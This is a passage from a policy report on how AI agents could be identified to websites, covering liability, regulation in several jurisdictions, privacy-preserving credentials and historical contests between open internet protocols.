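A public authority could also choose the standard, which would spare small companies from supporting five incompatible designs. But if the chosen format had a flaw, correcting it might take new regulations. Legislation is rarely faster to change than open protocols, which Marlinspike complained are slow to change.

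Finally, the government could run the registry. An operator refused by a public registry would usually have a right of appeal, which a company need not offer. But the government would hold a list of who runs which agents, and could remove an agent because it disliked what the agent was used for. The case for the first job is much stronger than for running the registry, and a government can do one without the other.

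### Who is liable for a delegated agent?

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) reviewed about 80 sources, including the rules of five jurisdictions, and found that none of the five had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its delegated authority.

The finding still appears to hold in December 2026, if it means that no statute divides liability among the companies in a delegation chain. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet dealt with who counts as accessing a computer under hacking law, and left other questions of liability open.

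Companies that use agents can still be liable under contract and negligence law, as they can when they use any other tool. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

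The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can use it to claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the traveller who paid €900 for the wrong ticket. She would have to rely on contract law and argue about which of the three companies' agents dropped her instructions, and those companies might be in three different countries.

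A legislature could settle this without choosing any technology by making whoever sends an order pay for a mistake in it, unless the sender's records show that the mistake came from someone else. The agency would then want to keep good records and know who ran the assistant that contacted it. The rule would still fail against an operator nobody could find, unless the airline had to bear the loss for dealing with a stranger. That would make airlines careful, perhaps so careful that they turned away every small operator.

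### What is binding and what is guidance

#### The United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Its work on identity had started that month with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to show how existing standards such as OAuth could work for agents inside a company. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with examples built from commercially available products.

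The paper leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources" for now, which excludes the airline's problem of dealing with an agent from a company it doesn't know. NIST had a sensible reason to start with agents on a company's own network, since the company controls both the agents and the systems there. But the project won't soon help websites decide which unfamiliar agents to trust.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post, argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system operating it. Many people now give an agent their own password instead, and Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. NIST admits that consumer agents are harder, because a business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and expects password sharing to continue unless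 the secure method is also easy. It also warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading, which makes the approvals weaker evidence.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The programme still described the demonstration project as planned. This work does not require private companies to identify their agents, and Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity.

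The US government is not ready to run a registry of everybody else's AI agents, because it still has trouble identifying its own. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August that agencies had no unified system for identifying them. His office planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

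#### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act is binding and has applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. One of the article's duties falls on providers of systems that interact directly with people, and DLA Piper (2026) includes AI agents among those systems. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

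The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) describes Article 50 as determining how agents "identify themselves", but the phrase has a narrower meaning here than it does for a relying party. The article requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require telling them who runs the AI or for whom it acts. The duty would not normally apply when the agency's agent orders a ticket from the airline's server, because no person is on the other end.

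The EU's digital identity rules address the problem more directly. Member states are due to offer citizens a digital wallet for proving their identity by the end of 2026, and Otsuka and colleagues think its cryptography could be extended to let people authorise agents. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would create European Business Wallets, which would let companies identify themselves digitally across borders and manage representation rights, meaning who may act for them. The booking agency could use one to prove its legal name, which it can't do with Web Bot Auth.

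The business wallet is not yet law. MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers gave the plan a first approval in September, and according to Telecompaper's *European Council adopts position on business wallet proposal*, the Council hoped for a political agreement by the end of the year. Using the wallet for agents would extend a system meant for companies' dealings with each other and with public bodies.

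#### China, Singapore and the ITU

China has binding rules that attach identity to AI services and their output. Otsuka and colleagues describe a filing system that creates an official record of each registered public-facing AI service. They also describe labelling rules, in force since September 2025, under which hidden data in AI-generated content must name the system that produced it, so an official could trace a fake image to a service. But an airline could not use either rule to find out which customer had sent an agent.

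Singapore's cyber security agency comes closest to describing a full scheme. In an October 2025 document on securing agents, it calls for each organisation to keep a registry of trusted agents, authenticate them with short-lived tokens, and stop them passing privileges to each other without explicit authorisation. The document supplements voluntary guidelines, although Otsuka and colleagues present these measures as requirements. Another Singaporean agency's framework for agents, published in January 2026, is also guidance.

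Governments and companies have sent the ITU many drafts, much like those at the IETF. Williams (2026), in *DNS-Centric Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, counted 18 contributions on agents. Five came from one Ukrainian company, three from India's telecommunications department, which proposes an agent registry, and two from South Korea, one of which combines DIDs with a shared ledger. None cited DNSid or the Agent Name Service by the name of its IETF draft. Williams had an interest in finding this gap, because he works for Infoblox, which sells domain name services, and wanted the ITU to take up domain names. His count is still a reason to doubt that moving the work to governments would produce a single design. ITU standards are also voluntary until a country writes them into its own law.

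| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it identify an agent's operator to a website? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding | No, it tells people that they are dealing with AI |
| European Business Wallets | Proposal | Possibly, if operators could attach agents to their wallets |
| NIST agent identity project | Planned guidance | Not at first, because it covers agents inside a company |
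| China's filing and labelling rules | Binding | No, they identify services and the source of content |
| Singapore's documents on agents | Guidance | Only if organisations shared their registries |
| ITU contributions | Drafts, voluntary even if adopted | Some would |

Otsuka and colleagues argue that these jurisdictions disagree about which problem identity rules should solve, so harmonising the rules would not be enough. The table supports their argument, since an international operator could obey every binding rule in it without the airline knowing who the operator is.

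### The Legal Entity Identifier

Governments have agreed on a common identifier before. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, regulators and trading partners struggled to work out who owed what to whom, partly because different databases used different names and codes for the same companies. In 2012 the G20 governments endorsed a plan for one worldwide code, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI).

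A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) has 20 characters. The last two are calculated from the others so that software can catch typing errors. Each LEI has a public entry that lists the company's legal name, address and, in many cases, parent company. Anyone can download the entire register for free.

A committee of public authorities from many countries oversees the system. Under it, a Swiss non-profit, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, sets operating rules and accredits issuers. Several dozen issuers, including stock exchanges and private firms, check applications and compete for customers. A company can switch issuers and keep the same code, so an issuer can't use the code to stop a customer from leaving.

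Companies bought LEIs mainly because they had little choice under the law. Since January 2018, EU rules have barred investment firms from carrying out many trades for client companies without an LEI. So many clients were unprepared that the EU's markets regulator allowed six months of leniency. The rule puts the burden on the relying party, in this case the investment firm. A supervisor needs to watch only these firms, which it already licenses, and they make their clients comply.

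The code has spread slowly where such rules don't apply. Well over two million entities have one, a small share of the world's companies. In 2019 the Financial Stability Board, the international body that had drawn up the plan, found that adoption was still low outside securities and derivatives markets. Companies must pay to renew their entry each year, and many stop once they no longer need the code for a trade, so their entries go out of date. Companies also report their own parent companies, and may decline to do so for certain reasons, such as a legal obstacle. That weakens the register's data on ownership, which a regulator tracing a group's debts would need most.

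Anyone can copy a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), so the Global LEI Foundation introduced a signed version in 2022. A company can use it to prove that the identifier is its own and that a particular person may act for it. The foundation is the root of trust for these credentials, so their users depend on a single body even when issuers compete.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) could be used to identify who runs an agent. The Agent Name Service already allows a company to add one to its registration. A company could have one LEI and thousands of agents, each signing with a key linked to it. But a person who runs an agent at home can't get an LEI unless they are in business, and most websites have no licence that a supervisor could threaten to withdraw. A "no LEI, no service" rule might work for large payments, where banks are involved anyway, but it would be a poor rule for looking up fares.

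### Article 45 and the browsers

The EU's dispute with browser makers was about a more dangerous power, the power to decide whom software must trust. Every browser has a list of certificate authorities, the organisations it trusts to confirm that a key belongs to a website. An authority on the list can generally vouch for any site, so one bad authority can put users of every site at risk. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Somebody used it to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists.

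In June 2021 the European Commission proposed changing Article 45 of the EU's identity regulation to require browsers to recognise "qualified" certificates. These state the legal name of a site's owner and come from issuers that national authorities have approved.

Supporters had two good points. First, an ordinary certificate shows that a browser has reached a certain domain, but a fraudster can own a domain, so the visitor may want to know which company is behind it. Second, a handful of browser makers, most of them American, decided which European issuers the web would trust, under rules they wrote themselves. Supporters thought publicly supervised audits were a more legitimate basis for trust. This second complaint resembles the one against Cloudflare's list.

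Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the near-final text in November 2023, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, campaigned against it. They warned that any member state could have an approved issuer vouch for a false key and then read people's encrypted traffic, even in other countries. The text also restricted browsers from imposing security checks beyond those in EU standards, so browser makers might have had to keep trusting a compromised issuer like DigiNotar until a government agreed that it was unsafe.

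The regulation that the EU adopted in 2024 still requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Browsers may not subject the certificates to further mandatory requirements. Small browser companies are exempt for their first five years. A new Article 45a lets a browser company take precautions against particular certificates if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach. The company must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor, among others. If the supervisor investigates and the certificate keeps its qualified status, the supervisor asks the company to end the precautions.

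The critics won a concession in the preamble, which says that the duty does not affect browsers' freedom to protect web traffic with the technology they think best. A preamble guides how courts read a law but can't override its articles, so this protects browsers less than an explicit exception would. A European technical standard offers a better solution by allowing a site to present two certificates, one for encryption, which the browser checks against its own list, and one that names the owner. A rogue state-approved issuer could then lie about who owns a site but could not use that second certificate to read its traffic.

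A law on agents could make the same separation. It could require the airline to accept a public credential as evidence of an operator's legal name, but still let the airline refuse the booking and stop trusting a compromised issuer without waiting for a supervisor.

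## The case against requiring agents to identify themselves

Some critics object to any system that helps a website find out who sent an agent, whether it is an open protocol, a company's list or a state credential. A site that can identify the agents visiting it can block the ones it dislikes and track the people behind the rest, and publishing the specification prevents neither. These critics would rather have sites respond to conduct, such as a flood of requests, without asking who is responsible.

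### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, criticised the IETF's work in June 2026. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026; republished by Techdirt, 2026) starts with the people who depend on automated access to public web pages. Journalists, researchers and watchdog groups use it to investigate discrimination and find security flaws. The Internet Archive uses it to preserve old copies of websites, and shoppers use it to compare prices. Some accessibility tools also need it.

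Noble objects to Web Bot Auth's use of cryptographic identification because it would let sites "more easily block anyone they wish", including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. If sites then admitted only bots on a preapproved list, they could charge for access, and researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay would lose it. Noble does welcome the working group's effort to protect sites from bots that overload them, and accepts that many publishers' worries about AI are reasonable.

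The argument depends on what sites would do with signatures, since Noble doesn't claim that the draft obliges anyone to sign. People's browsers don't sign, so a site can refuse only the unsigned visitors it recognises as programs. It would therefore turn away a researcher's unsigned program that openly gives its name, but miss a scraper that imitates Chrome.

The objection to requiring agents to identify themselves is strongest where a site has something to hide, because the site could use that identification to block agents investigating it. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, gives the examples of government sites blocking bots that track law enforcement and housing sites blocking bots that monitor discrimination.

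A website that can identify an agent could mislead it without blocking it. At the working group's meeting in November 2025, Daniel Gillmor asked participants to imagine a bot from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, checking what price an anonymous shopper would see. Samuel Schlesinger found the example very compelling, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). A shop that recognised the bot could show it a price of €180 while charging everyone else €220, and Consumer Reports would unknowingly publish the wrong price.

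Sites already discriminate crudely, though. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) describes how they block network addresses, which also shuts out anyone else using the same address and gives people blocked by mistake little recourse. A researcher who rents a cloud server may inherit a spammer's bad reputation, and she loses any good reputation she has built when the address changes. A signature would help her at sites that want her there, but it would probably hurt her at a site she is investigating.

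### What an agent's request gives away

Identification also affects the people who use agents. Flanagan points out that visiting several airline websites reveals little more than an interest in flying. An instruction to an agent may reveal the traveller's medical condition, the most she will pay, and the job interview she is keeping from her employer. No company involved in the trip needs all of this.

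Keeping an agent's limits private is awkward because the same limits make the agent accountable. In the flight booking, the record of a €150 limit helped an auditor blame the agency. But if the agency had told the airline the limit, the airline would have learned that it could charge €150 for a seat it might otherwise have sold for €110.

Flanagan also separates authority from identity. A theatre needs to know that an agent may spend €60 and that the payment is good, but it can sell the ticket without knowing whose agent it is. An airline needs the passenger's name only when she books, so her agent could search for fares without giving any name.

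### One trip, three websites

Suppose the traveller has diabetes and an interview in Oslo on 14 December. Her assistant visits three websites to prepare the trip:

| Website | What the assistant asks for | What the site learns |
|---|---|---|
| Job site | Confirmation of an interview in Oslo on 14 December | Somebody is looking for work |
| Pharmacy | Three days' insulin and a letter for airport security | Somebody has diabetes and is about to fly |
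| Airline | A seat to Oslo on 13 December for at most €150 | Her name, destination and budget |

With each request, the assistant sends the trace identifier "trip-58" and a delegation chain that begins with "user-381". Anyone who obtains the records from all three sites can use these to match them in seconds. Because the airline has the user's name, the matched records reveal who she is, that she has diabetes, and that she is looking for a job. A data broker could buy the records or an intruder could steal them, and a company that checks signatures for all three sites might already have them.

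Removing the trace identifier would not be enough, because it links only the requests within one task. "user-381" links everything she does through the assistant for as long as that identifier lasts. The signing key may link her requests too. If a large provider signs for a million users with one key, the key reveals almost nothing about her. If she runs the agent on her own computer with her own key, the key identifies her alone, and Web Bot Auth sends the key's fingerprint with every request. People who avoid large providers for privacy could therefore be the easiest to track.

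Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge these risks in their own auditing design. They add that the data sent along with a task can reveal the task's rough size and structure, and a name or pseudonym for each earlier participant. They consider the concern real because the same kind of tracing inside companies' computer systems is already used to profile accounts and look for weaknesses.

The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page puts authenticating the end user out of scope, along with tracking particular bots or giving them reputations. That keeps users' names out of the protocol, but an identifier for an agent with only one user can still come to identify that user.

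Websites and data brokers already track people in ordinary browsers, as Flanagan notes. But a person can delete a cookie, the small file that many sites use to recognise a browser, whereas she can't delete an identifier that a site requires her agent to show.

### Hiding the links between sites

#### A different identifier for each service

The assistant's provider could calculate a separate identifier for each site from a secret number, the user's account and the site's name. The job site might see "d03b", the pharmacy "77c2" and the airline "a91f". Each site could recognise or block a returning customer, but the sites couldn't match their records by identifier.

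The forums also couldn't warn each other. Chan and colleagues wanted several forums to be able to report the same spamming agent, but here each forum would know it by a different name. A court could still trace serious harm by ordering the provider to identify "a91f", and an auditor could trace it if the provider cooperated. Neither could do so if the provider had lost its secret, or was itself the culprit and lied.

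Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest something similar for delegation chains. When a request leaves a company, the company would replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless reference and keep the key to it in its own audit store. Outsiders would then depend on that company to explain its part in a dispute.

#### Identifiers that only an auditor can read

Kühlewind and Birkholz would also allow trace identifiers encrypted to a particular auditor. The three sites would store "trip-58" in encrypted form, and the auditor could later decrypt it and join the records. The encryption has to mix in new random data each time. Otherwise "trip-58" would become the same unreadable string at all three sites, which would link the records just as well as the original identifier.

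This preserves the most accountability, since sites lose only the ability to investigate by themselves, and a court could go straight to the auditor. But anyone who stole the auditor's key, or forced the auditor to use it, could connect the activity of every user whose records they could get. Splitting the key between two organisations would reduce this danger, but someone would still have to choose the organisations.

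#### Hashes in place of content

Logging only a hash of the pharmacy order doesn't hide a short order well, because an outsider can hash a list of likely medicines and look for a match. The pharmacy should therefore add a long random value to the order before hashing it, and keep that value private. A court can then check the order only if someone has kept both the order and the random value.

Hashing does not hide the identifiers attached to the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even an entry containing only a hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

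#### Hashed user IDs

In November, Cloudflare also introduced a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). This makes users more accountable to sites, since a shared agent otherwise hides them.

The privacy a hashed ID gives depends on what goes into the hash. If an operator hashed only an email address, every site would receive the same string, and anyone with a list of addresses could work out whose it was. Adding a secret and the site's name to the hash would give each site a different identifier. In either case, a court could ask the operator which account was responsible, though its owner might have opened it under a false name.

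### Anonymous credentials

All of these methods let somebody identify the user, but an anonymous credential can prove that an agent meets some condition without letting anyone, even the organisation that issued the credential, trace the agent to its user.

One way to do this is a blind signature, in which the issuer signs something it can't see. With a limit on use, it works in four steps:

1. The agent satisfies an issuer that it meets a condition, such as having a registered company as its operator.
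2. The agent picks a random number as a token and disguises it. The issuer signs the disguised number, and the agent removes the disguise.
3. The agent shows the token and signature to a website, which checks them with the issuer's public key and refuses any token it has seen before.
4. The issuer signs only, say, 100 tokens a day for each agent, which limits how many requests the agent can make.

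The disguise in the second step relies on arithmetic with remainders. A toy issuer could sign a number by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The exponent, seven, is secret. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 33, and seeing whether the remainder is the original number.

Suppose the token is 5. The agent chooses a secret number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. It sends 7 to the issuer. The issuer calculates 7⁷ = 823,543, divides by 33, and sends back the remainder, 28. The agent divides 28 by its secret and gets 14.

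14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, so 14 is a valid signature on the token, 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. When a website later shows the issuer 5 and 14, the issuer can't tell which agent they came from, because a different secret would have turned a different token into the same 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Cloudflare has accepted tokens from Privacy Pass, a family of protocols that includes blind signatures, since 2019 and now handles billions of them a day, according to its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). The company also describes a weakness, which is that if an agent receives 100 tokens and starts causing trouble after the fifth, nobody can cancel the other 95.

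#### Limits that each site sets

Newer designs give the website more control. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, who work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, want a site to be able to adjust its trust in an anonymous client based on the client's behavior (*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, 2026).

Rescorla and Barnes apply this design to bots. An agent first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks, for example, that the operator is a real company or has paid $100. The anchor then signs an endorsement. On its first visit to the airline, the agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows only that the agent holds an endorsement from this anchor and hasn't already used it there in the current period.

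The proof includes a number calculated partly from the airline's name and the period. A second attempt in the same period would produce the same number, so the airline would notice it. The pharmacy would get a different number, so the two sites couldn't match them. The airline then issues the agent a credential with a limit of, say, 500 requests.

#### What the sites give up

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge the drawbacks. A site can't put one bot on a blocklist or audit what it did, and must give every agent from the same anchor the same limit. An operator that registers ten times would get 5,000 requests. A $100 registration fee might deter a spammer from doing this, but it would also deter a student who wanted to register once. Password testing would be harder to spot, because the site couldn't tell that many attempts came from the same client.

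If the anchor had endorsed 2,000 agents, it could give a court 2,000 names, but neither it nor the airline would know which agent sent a particular request. Investigators would have to rely on network addresses, payments and delivery details. Cryptographers have designed group signatures, which hide the signer among many members but let a designated authority identify the signer. Rescorla and Barnes don't include such an authority, and adding one would bring back the problem of the auditor's key.

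The loss hardly matters when an agent is looking up fares, because the worst likely harm is too much traffic, which the limit deals with. But a bank would be foolish to accept the same credential for a €50,000 transfer. This is a good reason to make identification requirements depend on what the agent is doing.

The anonymity can also fail. An anchor with only three customers gives each of them little anonymity, and a site that acts as its own anchor could recognise its customers by secretly using a different key for each. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft has not yet had significant security analysis.

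Anonymous credentials also leave gatekeepers in place. Rescorla and Barnes point out that the system is simplest when most sites accept the same few anchors. An operator that those anchors reject would be in much the same position as one that Cloudflare has left off its list.

### Whether an optional signature stays optional

Web Bot Auth does not make signing compulsory, and the working group's charter requires it to address effects on the openness of the web. Supporters can reasonably say that EFF is arguing against a requirement nobody has proposed.

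Critics reply that sites could end up requiring identification even if nobody proposes a requirement. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop unsigned and 100 of them are abusive. The shop then offers faster service to agents that sign, and 800 of the 900 honest ones do. Of the 200 still unsigned, half are abusive. A shop that tolerated 10% abuse may well block all unsigned agents at 50%, including the 100 honest ones, whose behavior hasn't changed.

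Those 100 would probably include the operators with the fewest resources. At the November 2025 meeting, Gillmor expected that disguised bots would carry on as before and that the overall effect would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers. Cloudflare's list shows how that could happen. According to Nemethi, an agent must reach a certain volume of traffic to qualify, and Cloudflare removes it if it becomes inactive. A researcher who tests housing sites twice a year would struggle to stay on the list.

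A shop that refused every unsigned visitor would lose nearly all its customers, and this is the main deterrent to sites doing so. The deterrent could weaken if most customers came through agents, which Cloudflare thinks may happen soon, or if ordinary browsers began to send their own tokens.

Cloudflare concedes in its article on anonymous credentials that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A token that now proves someone solved a puzzle could later prove that they own an approved phone, and requiring it would exclude people with older phones. Cloudflare proposes to stop if people can no longer reach the web with a device and browser they built themselves. It still wants to go ahead because it expects sites without such tools to demand accounts or track visitors by the characteristics of their devices. This is a serious argument for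 anonymous credentials, but a weaker one for signatures that name the sender.

The working group's July agenda allotted 40 minutes each to signed requests and anonymous credentials (IETF, 2026), and in September the group adopted the signature draft by Meunier and Major. Meunier also co-wrote the anonymous design that Rescorla and Barnes build on, so the two approaches needn't exclude each other.

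There is little evidence yet that signing is becoming compulsory. So few of the legitimate agents in Arkose's figures carried a verified identity that most sites would probably lose business if they required one today. But although Chan and colleagues recommended that sites keep serving unsigned agents, Web Bot Auth doesn't oblige them to, and a shop that shows different customers different prices has a good reason to refuse unsigned agents.

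## Why some open internet protocols won and others lost

Cerf gives TCP/IP as an example of a design that won because it worked. The rival it beat was also an open standard, so openness alone can't explain the result. Other open protocols have lost to closed services. A few companies now set most of the rules for email, the usual example of an open protocol that won.

### TCP/IP against OSI

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) began in 1977, when British computer companies asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for network standards that would let different makers' machines work together. They wanted an alternative to the closed systems of IBM and the telephone monopolies. Computer makers, telephone companies and governments came to support OSI, as the historian Andrew Russell describes in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). Even the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP,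 ordered its agencies in 1988 to buy computers that used OSI.

OSI's design process was more open than TCP/IP's. Any interested party could take part, whereas Cerf and Kahn developed TCP/IP within a small group of contractors for ARPA, the US military's research agency. Russell argues that this openness caused OSI to fail. Companies with conflicting interests sat on the same committees, and IBM's representatives exploited their disagreements. When computer engineers and telephone engineers couldn't agree on how data should travel, they put both methods into the standard, which made it larger and more complex.

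TCP/IP was cheaper to adopt, mainly because American taxpayers had covered much of the early cost. ARPA paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, then forced its contractors to switch to it on 1 January 1983. Companies could use the TCP/IP software for free, but had to buy OSI's standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that TCP/IP was "free, available, you just have to load it", while OSI was more complete but expensive.

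By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had won. Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, says countries outside the United States had wasted billions of dollars on OSI and that most of the commercial gains went to American companies. Landweber helped build an early TCP/IP network, so he is not a neutral source, but he and Russell agree that OSI's procedures were too slow.

Government orders alone did not decide which protocol won. ARPA's order worked because the software existed and the network was small enough for everyone to switch on the same day, but the 1988 order told agencies to adopt a system that was still incomplete. A law requiring AI agents to use an unfinished identity standard could fail for the same reason.

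An open process became more important once many people depended on TCP/IP. In 1992 the internet's leaders recommended considering OSI technology to deal with a coming address shortage, and hundreds of engineers revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell's article, Crocker (2013) calls that a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker, who sat on the IETF's steering group in 1992, says the OSI option had a reasonable chance until the leaders chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the alternatives.

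### Internet mail against X.400 and closed mail services

In the 1980s many companies had several email systems that couldn't exchange messages directly. The oil company BP still had eleven in 1992, for about 33,000 users, according to Jakobs's *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?* Work on a common standard began in 1978, and the telephone monopolies' standards body published X.400, OSI's email system, in 1984. Nearly all Western governments and most large computer makers supported it. SMTP, the protocol for transferring internet mail, dates from 1982, but the internet still had only about 2,000 computers in 1986.

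Jakobs doubts that internet mail defeated X.400, at least at first, and instead blames the designers of X.400. A company that wanted X.400 had to install a full set of OSI protocols to get a single application, and some of those protocols did not yet exist. The standards body published only every four years, so it released X.400 unfinished rather than wait until 1988. The standard was 327 pages long and had so many options that two products could follow it and still be unable to exchange messages. The telephone monopolies had also arranged for international mail to pass through their own systems, where they could charge for it.

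Partridge (2025), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 69, Issue 11*, gives more weight to the competition. He recalls that several research networks already formed an effective worldwide mail system when work on X.400 began. X.400's designers tried to fix everything wrong with that system and add multimedia, which nobody yet knew how to do well. In the same discussion, Bob Purvy recalls that the network company 3Com hired a French firm to build X.400, but the software never worked properly and 3Com gave up.

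The contest between SMTP and X.400 took years to settle. Fleischman worked at Boeing, which could have afforded either system, and in May 1995 he was still comparing them for other engineers, nearly a year after asking those engineers for evidence (*SMTP versus X.400 results*, 1995).

Closed mail services lost more gradually. In *A Brief History of Internet Email*, Brannon remembers CompuServe as one of many separate systems that people called email. CompuServe and MCI Mail both connected to internet mail in 1989. Their customers could immediately write to people elsewhere, but they also had less reason to stay with a particular service.

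Users also lost a feature of X.400 that let senders know whether a message had arrived and whether the recipient had read it. Nearly thirty years later, Jakobs knew of no commercial product that supported the equivalent internet standard. A simple identity protocol for agents could likewise spread without the records needed to settle disputes. But the aviation industry continued to use X.400 for its operational messages, so a demanding protocol can survive in an industry that needs it enough.

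### XMPP against closed messaging

XMPP began in 1999 as a volunteer project called Jabber, and the IETF made it a standard in 2004. It competed with closed messaging services from AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo. Google adopted it for Google Talk in 2005 and opened the service to federation with other companies' servers on 17 January 2006. Jazayeri (2006), in *Open federation for Google Talk*, compared federation to email, where someone with a Gmail address can write to someone at a university. Google offered to connect with any provider that supported XMPP, and early partners included Earthlink and Tiscali. Google probably gained a lot from federation, since a new service has few people for its users to talk to.

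In May 2013 Google began replacing Talk with Hangouts, which dropped federation. According to EFF, Google did not notify its users of the change, and their contacts on other servers stopped appearing as available. For the time being, people could still connect to Google's own servers with other chat programs. Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?* (2013) describes a message sent from Apple's chat program arriving in Hangouts.

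Google said that new technical demands had forced a difficult decision. EFF replied that those demands didn't stop Google from publishing the new protocol. Federation had also caused problems before. According to an email from the Free Software Foundation (2013), Google had earlier suspended it as a "crude security measure" and then restored it. A large company bears some of the burden of letting strangers connect, and it benefits less from doing so once most of its users' friends have accounts with it.

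Much of the burden of Google's departure from XMPP fell on the people who still used it. In *Introducing Google Cloud Messaging XMPP Endpoint*, a message to a list for university network staff, Jesse (2013) expected to have to maintain up to three chat services, including Google's, Microsoft's and a local XMPP server. Closed services went on to dominate messaging. One of them, WhatsApp, used a modified version of XMPP internally, so the technology spread widely without federation.

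### OpenID against Facebook Login

OpenID, which began at the blogging service LiveJournal in 2005, let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The user typed a web address that identified her, and the site sent her to the provider responsible for that address, which confirmed that it was hers. Anyone could run a provider, and sites could accept users from providers they had never dealt with. Google, IBM, Microsoft, VeriSign and Yahoo joined the board of the OpenID Foundation in 2008.

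Large companies were more eager to issue OpenIDs than to accept them. A site that accepted them had to maintain the software and help visitors who had forgotten which provider they used. It might also learn little about a visitor except her web address.

In December 2008, Facebook opened its competing service, later called Facebook Login, to any website. The service gave sites a button that most visitors recognised and, with a visitor's permission, her name, photograph and list of friends. Visitors could also share what they did on a site with their Facebook friends, which brought the site more readers. Facebook learned which other sites its users visited. Many sites replaced OpenID with Facebook's service.

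OpenID's supporters then redesigned it on top of OAuth 2.0, which developers were already using, and published OpenID Connect in February 2014. Google and Microsoft adopted it, and it became the usual open format for signing in to one service with an account from another. But a site normally has to register with each provider in advance, so most sites offer only a few large ones, and users lost the freedom to use any provider they liked. The standard includes an optional way for sites to register automatically with new providers, but the largest consumer providers don't offer it.

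### Email's rules now come from a few providers

Email still uses an open format and lets people choose their provider, but it has become much more concentrated. Gmail has well over a billion users. Google and Microsoft also handle mail for many companies and universities that use their own domain names.

SMTP originally did not check the sender's address, so engineers later added three checks, all public specifications. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a signature, which the receiver checks with a key that the domain publishes. DMARC tests whether a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

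In April 2014 Yahoo used DMARC to ask receivers to reject any message with a yahoo.com sender address that failed DMARC's checks. This stopped some forgeries but also broke mailing lists. A list resends its members' messages from its own server and often changes the subject line, so messages from Yahoo users failed both checks. Other providers then rejected them, including some sent through the IETF's lists. The public specification allowed Yahoo to do this, but thousands of list operators had to find a workaround.

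Google went further in February 2024, requiring anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing messages, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025. SMTP requires none of this, so a company can follow SMTP perfectly and still have its mail refused by Gmail, with no standards body to appeal to.

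Openness still protects email users in some ways. A company that owns its domain can leave Google and keep its addresses. Google can't stop two other providers from exchanging mail, and any sender can implement the three checks without signing a contract with Google. These protections limit lock-in, but they don't stop a large provider from deciding whose mail reaches its users.
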